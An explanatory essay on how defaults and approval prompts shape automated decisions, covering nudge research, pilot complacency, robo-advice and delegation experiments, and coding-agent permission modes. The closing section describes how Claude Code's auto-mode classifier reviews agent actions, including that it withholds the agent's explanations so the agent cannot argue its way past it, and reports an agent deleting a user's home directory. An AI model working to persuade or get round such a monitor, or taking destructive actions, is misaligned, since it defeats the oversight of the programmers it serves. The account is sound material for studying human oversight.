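# Manual or automatic by default: how default settings and confirmation steps affect high-stakes automated decisions

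## Defaults, friction and reliance on automation

Software that can act for a person may, by default, leave the task to them, propose an action and wait for permission, or go ahead unless somebody stops it. The software's designer chooses the default, and most users encounter it before they have thought about the choice. Economists have studied how defaults affect people's choices, mainly in pension plans and organ donation. Engineers and psychologists who work on cockpits have studied how well people check a machine that is usually right. Any design that asks a person to approve an automated decision depends on both the effect of the default and how well the person checks.

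A household assistant reads a roofing firm's invoice and prepares a transfer of £2,400. In one version of the screen, the account holder sees the payee, the amount and two buttons, "Approve" and "Reject". If she does nothing, no money moves. In the other version, she sees the same payee and amount above the line "This payment goes out at 6 p.m." and a "Stop" button. If she does nothing, the roofer gets paid. Both screens give her the same payment details and let her change the outcome with a single tap, but they differ in what happens if she doesn't respond.

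A default is what happens unless a person chooses otherwise. The screen with the "Approve" button has a manual default, meaning the person decides or approves and automation acts only with her permission. The screen with the "Stop" button has an automatic default, meaning the system acts unless she intervenes. Suppose a fraudster sent the invoice with his own bank details on it. An account holder who never looks at the screen loses £2,400 under the automatic default but nothing under the manual one (though if the invoice was genuine, she pays the roofer late). If she taps "Approve" without reading, however, she loses the same £2,400. Much of the case for manual defaults depends on how often people approve without reading.

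Choice architecture is the way a designer presents options, including their order, the default and the effort each one takes. Friction is extra time, effort or steps between a person and an option. An approval prompt is a request to allow or deny one proposed action. A soft stop is a warning that the user can dismiss before continuing. A hard stop is a block that the user cannot pass alone, or can pass only through a separate and burdensome step, such as phoning a bank's fraud desk. Delegation is handing a decision to someone or something else, for one payment or for all future payments. An override is a human decision that replaces what the system recommended or would have done.

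Friction can slow either automated or manual action, depending on where it is added, a distinction often missing from discussions of "adding friction". A password required before each automatic payment slows the automated system, but a tedious form for people who prefer to pay their own bills slows them down and pushes them towards automatic payment.

### Four ways to share a decision

Many designs fall between fully manual and fully automatic. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report on automating the control of US airspace, describes a ten-level scale that runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides and acts, ignoring the human. Four arrangements matter most for the question of defaults.

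| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Level on the National Research Council's scale |
|---|---|---|
| The person acts alone | No action | 1 |
| The system advises | No action | 2 to 4 |
| The system acts after approval | No action | 5 |
| The system acts unless vetoed | The action goes ahead | 6 |

Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent on the scale, but the default changes between them. At level 5 the system acts only if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a restricted time, so a supervisor who is absent or busy is treated as consenting. Above level 6 the person learns of the action afterwards, only on asking, or perhaps never. Advice and approval are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. A controller who receives a suggested instruction for an aircraft may speak it over the radio or relay it with one keystroke, and with the keystroke,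 taking advice is nearly the same as approving an action.

The Council's panel also proposed that the level of automation should be lower when the consequences of an action are more uncertain and risky. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller is predictable and fairly safe. Sending an instruction to a cockpit is less so, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. By the same reasoning, an assistant might pay the monthly electricity bill by itself but wait for permission before paying a roofer whose account number it has never seen. The rule assumes, however, that a person will check the actions the machine isn't trusted to take alone.

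Cockpit researchers distinguish two ways of managing automation. Under "management by consent", the automation may act only after the pilot has explicitly agreed. Under "management by exception", it can start actions on its own, and the pilot steps in when something looks wrong. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference moved towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them at some point.

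People can like a safeguard without using it well. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents in which air traffic control sent them a series of clearances, or instructions on where and how to fly. Each descent contained a conflict that a careful pilot should have refused or corrected. The pilots often missed it, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine proceed.

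The kind of error pilots missed matters for anyone designing an approval prompt. An earlier account of this work, Olson and Sarter's (1999) *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, separated goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the problem is in the instruction itself, such as a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expected when carrying it out. Pilots were particularly bad at catching implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

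*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes flight computers that delete all stored altitude restrictions when the crew selects a new landing runway. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the crew to respect the restrictions. A pilot who selects a new runway and sees it on the display has no reason to look for a deletion she didn't request. According to Olson, pilots in modern cockpits have largely replaced a general scan of the instruments with checks of particular indications, to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. Such checks are much more likely to catch missing actions than extra ones. An approval prompt that reads "Pay roofer, £2,400" encourages the same kind of check. If the assistant has also changed the payee's stored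 bank details, a person who confirms the name and the amount will find nothing wrong.

In Olson's simulator work, pilots knew less about the current state of their aircraft when a system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically than when they typed them in by hand. They were less likely to notice an impossible clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude, and when the aircraft began to climb, some of them looked for a fault in the autopilot. Typing in the clearance adds friction, but it also seems to have kept pilots informed. A second reviewer catches relatively few of the errors, since both crew members share much the same picture of the situation.

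In his doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) associated pilots' poor detection with high trust in air traffic control, but also with low trust in the automation. He explained the misses mainly by the pilots' inability to form expectations about what the system would do next, together with feedback too poor to alert them when it did something else. Trusting the automation less would not fix either problem, so the finding counts against simply advising people to trust machines less.

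All the pilots in the consent experiment worked under a consent regime, so its results can't be used to compare consent with exception. The experiment does show that trained professionals in a simulator regularly consented to things they would not have wanted, even though they had the authority to refuse.

### Why defaults hold

The pilots had to respond to each proposal, whereas a default applies even if people never respond. Behavioural scientists usually give three explanations for why so many people keep the default.

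One explanation for why people keep default settings is that changing them takes a little work now for a benefit later, and people put such work off. Even a small effort can be enough to prevent the change, because a person who intends to make it next week can go on intending to for years. Another explanation is implied endorsement. Users may read the default as advice from whoever set it, so if the bank's assistant asks before every payment, they may infer that the bank thinks the assistant needs supervision. A third explanation is that people treat the default as what they already have, and they feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Someone whose payments have always waited for her approval will see the automatic setting as a loss of control, while someone who started with the automatic setting will see approval prompts as a chore.

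Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, sorted earlier experiments by these mechanisms, which they label ease, endorsement and endowment. Defaults had larger effects when they worked through endorsement or endowment. This counts against the common view that defaults work only by exploiting laziness. It also means a default can have less effect when users distrust the company that set it.

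Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, argue that the effort account should separate mechanical costs from information costs. Mechanical costs are the clicks, forms and signatures needed to opt out. Information costs are whatever a person would have to learn in order to choose well. For a pension, the mechanical cost is ticking a box during enrolment, while the information cost includes projecting a lifetime's income. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar dispute the standard view that information costs, like mechanical costs, make a default sticky. People who find it too much effort to learn about their options may still opt out on a hunch, and Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call a default "slippery" when many people leave it without understanding it.

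Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's theory fits software settings rather well. Switching a payment assistant from manual to automatic takes one tap, but hardly any users can estimate how often it errs, how large the errors are and whether the bank will refund them, which they need to know to decide whether to switch. A manual default that is easy to leave may therefore fail to protect the people who have thought least about the risk. Information can also lead people to leave a default. They cite an experiment in Afghanistan in which substantially more employees left the default savings rate after a financial consultation.

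The effort of thinking also affects delegation. *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which online participants faced 18 small investment problems, with $2 to invest in each. They could pay 25 cents to have their own choice carried out, or pay nothing and accept the choice of a stranger called Pat, whom the researchers had picked because Pat's choices were typical. Participants who had already chosen an option for each problem, and could keep control by letting that choice stand, handed the decision to Pat 31% of the time. Those who had not chosen beforehand, and had to consider the options and pick one to keep control, did so 55% of the time. A third group had chosen earlier but had to choose again to keep control. They handed over the decision 46% of the time, so unfamiliarity with the problems cannot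 fully explain the difference.

Pat is a person, and the stakes were a couple of dollars, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to software. The direction of the effect matters more than its size. When a manual setting makes people work through each decision from the beginning, staying in charge takes more effort, and some people will give up the decision altogether. A design that remembers the user's last decision would reduce that effort.

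### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that a default shifts choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, they report that when there are two options, people choose the preselected one 27 percent more. If people's leanings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.68 standard deviations would, for example, take an option from about 37% of choices to about 63%. Most of the studies found a positive effect, but several found no statistically significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default.

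*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts the best-known experiment on organ donation, in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default and 42% when it was not. When the researchers set no default and asked participants to choose, 79% agreed, a result that summaries often omit. Compared with having no default, requiring people to opt in lowered agreement by 37 percentage points, while making donation the default raised it by only 3. This suggests considering another design for automated systems, a set-up screen that requires users to choose between manual and automatic operation before continuing. Their choices would show what they prefer without a default, but not whether those preferences are wise.

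Researchers disagree about how far to trust the average effects. Journals have tended to publish experiments that worked, so a meta-analysis that pools published results has the same bias. Maier and colleagues (2022) re-analysed a large collection of choice-architecture experiments with a published average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. After they corrected for publication bias, the average fell to 0.04. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the complete records, including failed trials, of two American "nudge units", teams that run behavioural trials for government agencies. The units' interventions raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points for those published in academic journals. They attributed most of the difference to selective publication.

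Neither result shows that defaults are ineffective. The government trials mostly tested letters, reminders and changes of wording, which are weaker tools. The corrected analysis was inconclusive about changes to the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults. Defaults appear to be among the stronger tools in choice architecture, but 0.68 is probably too high a forecast for a new context, and the variation between contexts seems to matter more than the average. *The Limits of Defaults* likewise describes recent effects as smaller and less consistent than the early ones.

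Pensions provide the longest record of what happens after the first choice. In the classic American study, Madrian and Shea (2001) found that 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when the employer enrolled them automatically, against about 50% when they had to sign up. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out that about 60% of employees opted out of the old default, which was to save nothing, and that a similar share opted out of the usual automatic contribution of 3% of pay. Many of those who left the 3% rate stayed in the plan at a different rate, so they kept the default enrollment but not the default contribution.

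A later paper, *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi and colleagues, 2024), examined nine American workplace plans and included effects of job changes that the early studies had left out. Employees change jobs often, sometimes before they have earned the right to keep the employer's contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they leave. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by about 0.6% of income. That is worth having over a working life, but it is much smaller than the 36-point jump in sign-ups might suggest. Some of the researchers had helped build the original case for automatic enrolment, so the result is harder to attribute to hostility towards the policy.

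### Why people who approve still miss errors

If the account holder keeps the manual default and still approves her payments one by one, catching the fraudulent invoice depends on her attention. The research on automation is less encouraging about this than the research on defaults is about whether people keep the manual setting.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the classic laboratory demonstration. Forty people flew a simple desktop flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After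 about 20 minutes, the participants with constant automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation kept changing.

People settled into leaving the automated routine alone when it stayed equally good or equally poor for a whole session, but kept checking it when its performance varied. When they no longer had to steer or manage fuel and only had to watch for malfunctions, detection was very efficient and reliability made no difference. They were able to see the failures, but stopped looking for them when other tasks needed their hands and eyes, as can happen when someone gets a payment prompt while cooking dinner.

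This reduced checking of an automated system because it usually works is called automation complacency. The closely related term automation bias means following a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the two together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and described two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system gave no alarm. For example, she doesn't question the invoice because the assistant did not flag it. In a commission error, she does something wrong because the system recommended it, such as paying the fraudster because the assistant had marked him "verified".

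According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and working in teams does not remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey trace both problems to how people divide their attention among competing demands. If they are right, a notice telling users to review each action carefully will do little, because it does not reduce those demands. Designers could instead cut the number of things people have to check, or try cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see or accept a machine's answer.

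Rare errors are the hardest to catch, partly because people must check so many correct cases to find one. Suppose one payment in 500 is wrong and reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds. Someone who reads every prompt spends almost three hours for each wrong payment she finds. For the other 499 payments, skimming gives the same result as careful reading, so she learns that careful reading is unnecessary. If she then misses the wrong payment, she may not find out for weeks, if at all. Experiments in which the automation failed only once over several sessions support this. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired people's monitoring, which grew worse as they gained experience with the system.

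As an assistant improves, it makes fewer wrong proposals, but its reviewer also catches a smaller share of them. Total harm may still fall, and very likely will if the assistant is much better. But the reviewer's old catch rate (the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops) no longer applies, so combining it with the assistant's new, lower error rate gives a wrong estimate. A long run of harmless prompts wears attention down in a similar way, a decline known as approval fatigue, which developers who supervise coding agents know well.

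### Four outcomes to keep apart

When people say a manual default "works", they can mean any of several results, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. The payment example has four such results.

The setting is the mode people end up in, measured by the share of account holders who still have approval prompts switched on after six months. Delegation is how much of the deciding they hand over, and it can differ from the setting. Someone who approves every prompt unread has a manual setting but has delegated nearly everything, while someone with automatic payments may check the list each evening and stop the odd one. Errors caught is the share of wrong proposals that people stop. Measuring it requires knowing which proposals were wrong, so researchers usually have to plant the errors. Final harm or benefit is the money lost to fraud and late fees, weighed against the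 hours spent on prompts and the payments wrongly refused.

Each of these can change without the next one changing. Automatic enrolment changed the setting of more than a third of new employees but added well under 1% of income to long-run saving. The Boeing 757 pilots formally made every decision, which is the arrangement most pilots say they prefer, and still let faulty actions through. Conversely, someone whose assistant is more accurate than she is may catch none of its errors and still be better off. A company's count of customers who kept their approval prompts switched on doesn't show how many fraudulent invoices those customers paid.

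## Investing with an algorithm: advice, automatic action and the effort of choosing

Researchers can rarely measure how much a default helps or harms people, because they seldom know what the best decision would have been. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by building a small artificial market in which they could calculate the best portfolio for each investor. One group of participants invested alone. The other two groups had a robo-adviser, a program that picks a mix of investments to suit its client. Investors in the advice group had to carry out its recommendations themselves if they wanted to follow them, while in the automatic group the program carried them out unless the investor overrode it.

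### A market with a known best answer

In May 2022 the researchers recruited 1,000 people whose ages and incomes roughly matched those of the UK population. In a first session they measured each person's attitude to risk, described the market and told people in the robo-adviser groups what the program would do. They then asked participants whether they wanted to invest. About 80% signed up in every group, so the prospect of a program moving their money made little difference to how many people signed up. The investing began with 256 people on their own, 242 with advice and 244 with automatic investment.

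Each investor started with £50 and could reallocate it once a week for ten weeks, with a weekly reminder by email. At the end, the researchers drew 100 investors at random and paid them what their portfolios were worth. Each week, a random draw selected one of three equally likely "states", which determined the returns. The table shows what £100 in each asset became after one week.

| Asset | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Available |
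|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £90 | £90 | £90 | Weeks 1–10 |
| B | £280 | £10 | £10 | Weeks 1–10 |
| C | £10 | £280 | £10 | Weeks 4–10 |
| D | £120 | £120 | £36 | Weeks 7–10 |

Asset A represents cash during inflation, though it loses value much faster than real cash. B and C break even on average, but each loses 90% of its value in two states out of three. Splitting money equally between B and C keeps the same average and removes much of the risk. £100 then becomes £145 in states 1 and 2 and falls to £10 only in state 3.

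Asset D always pays less than a particular mix of A, B and C. Putting £40 in A and £30 each in B and C returns £123 when £100 in D would return £120, and £42 when D would return £36. Economists call an asset "dominated" when some alternative beats it in every state, and nobody has a good reason to hold one. D can still look attractive because, compared with any other single asset, it pays more in two of the three states.

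Each week, the program moved the money of people in the automatic group into its recommended portfolio if they did nothing. In the other groups, doing nothing left the money where it was, which in the first week was entirely in A.

A portfolio can change a great deal even when the investor moves no money. Someone with £20 in A and £30 in B has 60% of her money in B, the risky asset. After a week in state 1, she has £18 in A and £84 in B, so B's share has risen to 82%. Moving money back to suitable proportions is called rebalancing, and investors outside the automatic group had to do it by hand.

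### Putting a price on risk

Cautious investors should hold different portfolios from those willing to gamble, so the researchers measured each person's attitude to risk. Each person chose one of five lotteries, each with two equally likely prizes. The safest paid 95p either way, and the riskiest paid either 5p or about £2.08. The researchers used this choice to assign each person a coefficient of risk aversion, γ (gamma), between 0 and 3. They assumed that an investor gets utility of w^(1−γ)/(1−γ) from wealth w. With γ = 0, only the average outcome matters. As γ rises, losses weigh more heavily against gains of the same size.

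The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed sum that a person would find just as good. A coin toss that pays £60 or £40 has an average payout of £50. For someone with γ = 2, utility is −1/w. The average of −1/60 and −1/40 is −1/48, so the toss is worth £48 to her, and she would give up £2 of the average payout to avoid the uncertainty. A person with γ = 0 would value the toss at the full £50.

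For each week, Lambrecht and colleagues calculated the certainty equivalent, per pound invested, of the best available portfolio and of the one the investor held. They multiplied each set of ten weekly figures together and applied both products to the initial £50. The investor's loss is the difference between the two results. It depends on what the investor chose before each draw, so luck in the draws doesn't affect it.

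The program recommended the allocation that maximised this certainty equivalent. From week 4, it kept 89% of a γ = 2 investor's money in A and split the rest between B and C. For an investor with γ = 0, it put nothing in A.

### What the investors did

| Outcome | Alone | Advice | Automatic unless overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing in the right direction, share of weeks | 19% | 40% | 90% |
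| Correct hedging with B and C | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Share of money in D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Investors holding only A in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Investors opening the page in week 10 | 36% | 42% | 56% |
| Average loss in certainty equivalent | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

Rebalancing counted as "in the right direction" if the new portfolio had a higher certainty equivalent than the one carried over from the week before. In the automatic group, the program rebalanced by default, so the 90% figure mostly measures how often people let it do so. In about 10% of weeks, they overrode it and ended up with a worse portfolio. The researchers did not include the hedging comparison in their original plan, and they call it exploratory.

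The cash figures are the most striking in the table, but they are a poor guide to harm because the loss from holding only cash depends heavily on γ. An investor who kept everything in A for ten weeks finished with £17.43. For someone with γ = 2, the best possible strategy had a certainty equivalent of only about £18.25, so staying in A cost around 80p. For someone with γ = 0, it cost over £32. Most participants had chosen fairly cautious lotteries, so a good part of the £10.00 average loss among people investing alone probably came from holding too much risk, or the wrong kind, rather than too much cash. The automatic group had almost no all-cash investors partly because the program always recommended at least a little of B or C, so only an override could leave someone entirely in A.

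Advice alone cut the average loss by £4.63, from £10.00 to £5.37. Carrying out the same advice automatically by default cut it by a further £2.82. On these averages, advice accounts for roughly three-fifths of the total benefit and automatic action for two-fifths.

The proportions differ greatly between mistakes. Automatic action made hardly any difference to holdings of the dominated asset, D. This makes sense because people acquired D only by buying it, so the default had little to correct, and advice on what to hold was enough for most people. Failing to rebalance is a mistake of neglect, and there the default more than doubled the success rate achieved with advice. An automatic default seems most useful where harm builds up because people fail to act.

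Even the £2.82 reflects more than the default. People in the advice group had to enter their allocation themselves, while people in the automatic group could confirm the program's plan or ignore the page. No group had the arrangement in between, where the program prepares the trades and waits for a tap on "Approve". Such a group would show how much of the £2.82 came from the effort of typing in percentages and how much from not having to respond at all. This is the most important missing comparison for anyone choosing between approval prompts and automatic action.

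Given the cockpit research on complacency, it is surprising that people whose portfolios were managed automatically opened the page more often than people who had to manage their own. About two-thirds of them were checking the portfolio or confirming the program's decision, and the other third came to change it. Automatic action evidently didn't make these investors lose interest, but the program never made an error, so we can't tell from their visits how often they would have caught one.

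### If the algorithm were wrong

The experiment's main limit is that its algorithm was optimal by construction. An investor who always followed it had a loss of zero, and every departure that reduced a portfolio's value was a human mistake, so more automation was almost certain to help. Lambrecht and colleagues acknowledge that they studied an ideal robo-adviser, and note that some commercial ones recommend portfolios mainly from a client's goals and time horizon and give little weight to the client's attitude to risk.

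People's reasons for overriding the program are somewhat worrying. In the automatic group, investors who opened the page strayed further from the program's advice after a week in state 3, when all the risky assets lost money, and also once D became available. One participant emailed the researchers that D was "clearly the most attractive of the choices" and that the bot would have to be overruled. Neither an unlucky week nor a tempting asset is good evidence that a program has made a mistake, so people who respond to them may not respond when it has.

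The program could misclassify some clients, because its only information about them was one choice among five lotteries, and a person can misread a lottery. If it classed a cautious investor (γ = 2) as an adventurous one (γ = 0.2), it would put 81% of her money in B and C from week 4. By the experiment's formula, each pound in that portfolio would be worth about 55p to her after a week, compared with about 90.5p in the right portfolio and 90p in asset A alone.

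If she never looks at her account, automatic investment gains her half a penny per pound each week when the program classifies her correctly and costs her 35p when it makes this mistake. For this to beat staying in A on average, the program must misclassify fewer than about 1.5% of people like her. This is an extreme error, chosen to make the point, and a client losing money that fast might well notice. But the experiment could not have detected even a mistake this large, because it used the same lottery choice to set the advice and to judge the result. A misclassified investor who followed the bad advice would have had a recorded loss of zero.

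The comparison changes again for an investor who trades badly instead of staying in A. People investing on their own lost £10.00 on average, and a program that makes occasional mistakes could easily do better. An automatic default is therefore better when the program's uncorrected mistakes cost less than the mistakes people make, or fail to correct, when the decision is theirs. The better default can differ between two people using the same product.

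When an algorithm only gives advice, people follow just part of it, whether it is good or bad. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, then showed each one of two AI-generated portfolios and let them revise their choices. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 had produced the portfolios from the same information, but one portfolio was much more aggressive. People's final choices reflected about 37% of the difference between the two portfolios. Which portfolio they saw affected how much risk they took but had no detectable effect on their expected return per unit of risk. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference either.

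When people have to act on an algorithm's advice themselves, much of its error never affects their money, whereas an automatic default exposes everyone who doesn't check to the full error. In the final week of the ten-week experiment, 44% of the automatic group did not open the page.

Partly following advice helps only if people reject more of the bad advice than of the good, and the evidence that they do is weak. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants worked with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time, and their overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Random overrides would have introduced three errors for every one they corrected, so the participants' judgement was at best moderately better than chance. Richer displays of the advice changed how often participants followed it but did not make them better at telling when it was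 wrong.

Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, modelled enrolment in American workplace pensions and compared a default with a rule that makes everybody choose. In their model, compulsory choice does better when people have widely varying needs and tend to procrastinate, because any single default would suit many of them badly and they would be slow to leave it. A default does better when people know little about finance. A robo-adviser that tailors its portfolios weakens the case for compulsory choice, provided its questions sort people correctly.

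Evidence from commercial services suggests that investors may not always check default settings against their own preferences. Bräuer (2021), as reviewed in *Agentic AI* (2026), found that investors who had previously held only shares stayed at a robo-adviser's default of 50% in shares, and that first-time users were the least likely to change it. People who had recently chosen to hold 100% in shares would be expected to object if they were checking, although 50% may have been the better level for them.

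A firm may also choose a default for reasons of its own. Between 2015 and 2018, the robo-adviser run by Charles Schwab, an American broker, placed part of each client's portfolio in cash. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the firm's own data showed that under most market conditions this cash would earn clients less money for the same risk. Schwab moved the cash to an affiliated bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Three subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Errors in measuring risk might give some clients too much risk and others too little, but an allocation chosen for the firm's profit shifts all clients in the same direction. Clients who trusted the stated method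 had little reason to override the allocation.

### When effort pushes people to delegate

With a manual setting, people may also neglect their investments if they have no one to hand the job to, an effect that the investment results only partly show. By week 10, nearly two-thirds of the people investing alone had stopped opening the page. People who find a choice tiring can hand it over when somebody else is willing to decide.

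In the experiment by Dykstra and colleagues described earlier, people were more willing to leave an investment choice to Pat, the stranger with typical tastes, when keeping it meant choosing afresh. Those who had not yet thought about the problems may have believed Pat would do better. To test this, the researchers replaced Pat with a random draw from the menu. People handed over fewer decisions, but the pattern remained. They gave up the choice 21% of the time when their earlier decision would stand and 36% of the time when they had to choose afresh. Leaving the decision to chance also saved them the 25-cent fee for keeping control.

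The effect was smaller but still present when participants knew exactly what Pat had chosen. They gave up 68% of decisions when they had to choose again, compared with 60% when an earlier choice would stand. The gap was smaller partly because about half of the earlier choices matched Pat's, so keeping control in those cases would have meant paying 25 cents for the same result. Saving time doesn't seem to explain much of the effect, since participants who already knew the problems but had to choose again spent about 17 minutes on the study, the same as those whose earlier choices stood.

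In another follow-up experiment, participants delegated more decisions when doing so saved them the effort of choosing. One group had to state their own choice for every problem, even those they handed to Pat, so delegating saved them no thought. They delegated 43% of decisions. The other group usually didn't have to think about the problems they handed to Pat, and they delegated 52%.

Although the delegate was a person and not a program, these experiments suggest how a manual default could defeat its own purpose. Suppose a payment assistant makes its user type a reason each time she approves a bill herself but asks for nothing once she switches on automatic payment. Only people who keep approving their own bills have to make the extra effort, and each bill gives them another reason to switch. A designer who wants people to think could ask for as much thought with either option, for example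 by having the user set a spending limit and name her trusted payees before she turns on automatic payment.

### Preferring an adviser, earning more with a delegate

However, people do not always choose the option that takes the least effort. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, so a trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same AI model. The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept or change. The Coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. On every turn, players could ignore the AI and act for themselves.

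When participants were asked which AI they would use again, 44% chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Those who chose the Advisor often said they liked keeping control, much as airline pilots did when asked about automation that waits for their consent. But groups did best with the Delegate. In an earlier study, groups without AI captured about 54% of the gains that perfect trading would have produced. Access to the Delegate was associated with about 8 percentage points more, compared with under 3 for the Coach and under 1 for the Advisor.

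The preference for the Advisor is statistically robust, but the Delegate's advantage isn't, because its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 when Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help. The players without AI took part in a separate study, so differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap. The AI also took about ten seconds to answer in a sixty-second turn, which hurt the Advisor and the Coach more because players then had to read the answer and decide what to do with it.

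Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter", meaning that people altered or ignored good suggestions. Players who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Only 30% of players revised their offer after hearing from the Coach. The filter clearly existed, but judging by the trading figures, it seems to explain rather little of the gap. Accepted offers made with the Advisor's help were about as numerous as the Delegate's and created an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 3.29. By these figures, nearly nine-tenths of the gap in total gains between Advisor and Delegate games came from trades in which people had written the offer without any AI. Such offers were more numerous in Delegate games and created an average gain of 3.11, compared with 2.68 in Advisor games.

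Zhu and colleagues raise two possible explanations, which the experiment can't separate. The other players may have learned to trade more boldly from the Delegate's good offers, or the better bargainers may have been the ones who chose to play by hand when the only help available was a Delegate they couldn't veto.

They suggest a compromise called a "veto window", in which the AI queues a move, shows its reasons and goes ahead unless the player stops it in time. The automatic group in the investment experiment had a similar arrangement, with a week to object, and did better than the group given only advice. Nobody has tried a veto window in the bargaining game, and a player with less than a minute to check each move might feel obliged to read them all, which would bring back much of the effort that delegation saves.

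## Coding agents: the change from manual to automatic approval

A programmer using a coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, whereas the investors in the ten-week experiment made one decision a week. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read files, edit them and run commands. The programmer describes a task, such as repairing a failing test, and the model proposes a first step. A program called a harness carries out the step and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next one. A session can run to hundreds of steps, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), and each step has the same access to the machine as the programmer.

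Under manual approval, the harness stops before an action and shows it to the programmer. If the agent tries to delete a folder of old build files, for example, the prompt displays the command, and the programmer can allow it, refuse it, or allow it along with later commands of the same kind. Understanding the command takes some knowledge of command-line syntax, because one character can change what gets deleted. In an incident that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because the command line treats a bare tilde as shorthand for that directory.

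Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several permission modes for Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. Three of them are most relevant here.

| Mode | Runs without review | Who or what reviews the rest | If the programmer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The programmer | The agent waits |
| Auto | Reading files and editing files in the project | A classifier | The agent carries on |
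| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Nobody | The agent carries on |

The classifier is a second AI model that decides whether an action may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first is a quick check, tuned to err towards blocking, that answers only yes or no. On 10,000 real actions from employees' work, it stopped 8.5% of the harmless ones, so anything it flags goes to a slower check that reasons about the action before deciding. With both stages, only 0.4% of harmless actions were stopped. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

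In auto mode, the agent's actions go ahead without the programmer's approval unless a classifier blocks them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts come back. By default the classifier blocks deployments to production (the live systems that customers use), mass deletion of cloud storage, commands that overwrite shared code history, and many other actions. The programmer can clear many of these blocks by naming the specific action in a message.

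### From preview to default

Auto mode went from an experimental option to the starting setting in less than five months.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Research preview on the Team plan, with manual approval still the default |
| Early June | Optional on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| July | The mode called "default" becomes "Manual", and auto mode becomes available to all users |
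| 14 August | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 28 September | Default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and provider |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces the same default for most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team, starting the following week |

Anthropic announced the preview in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), where it defended the existing default as "purposefully conservative" but conceded that this default kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found that, by default, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent's own editing tools write anywhere in the project without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked first.

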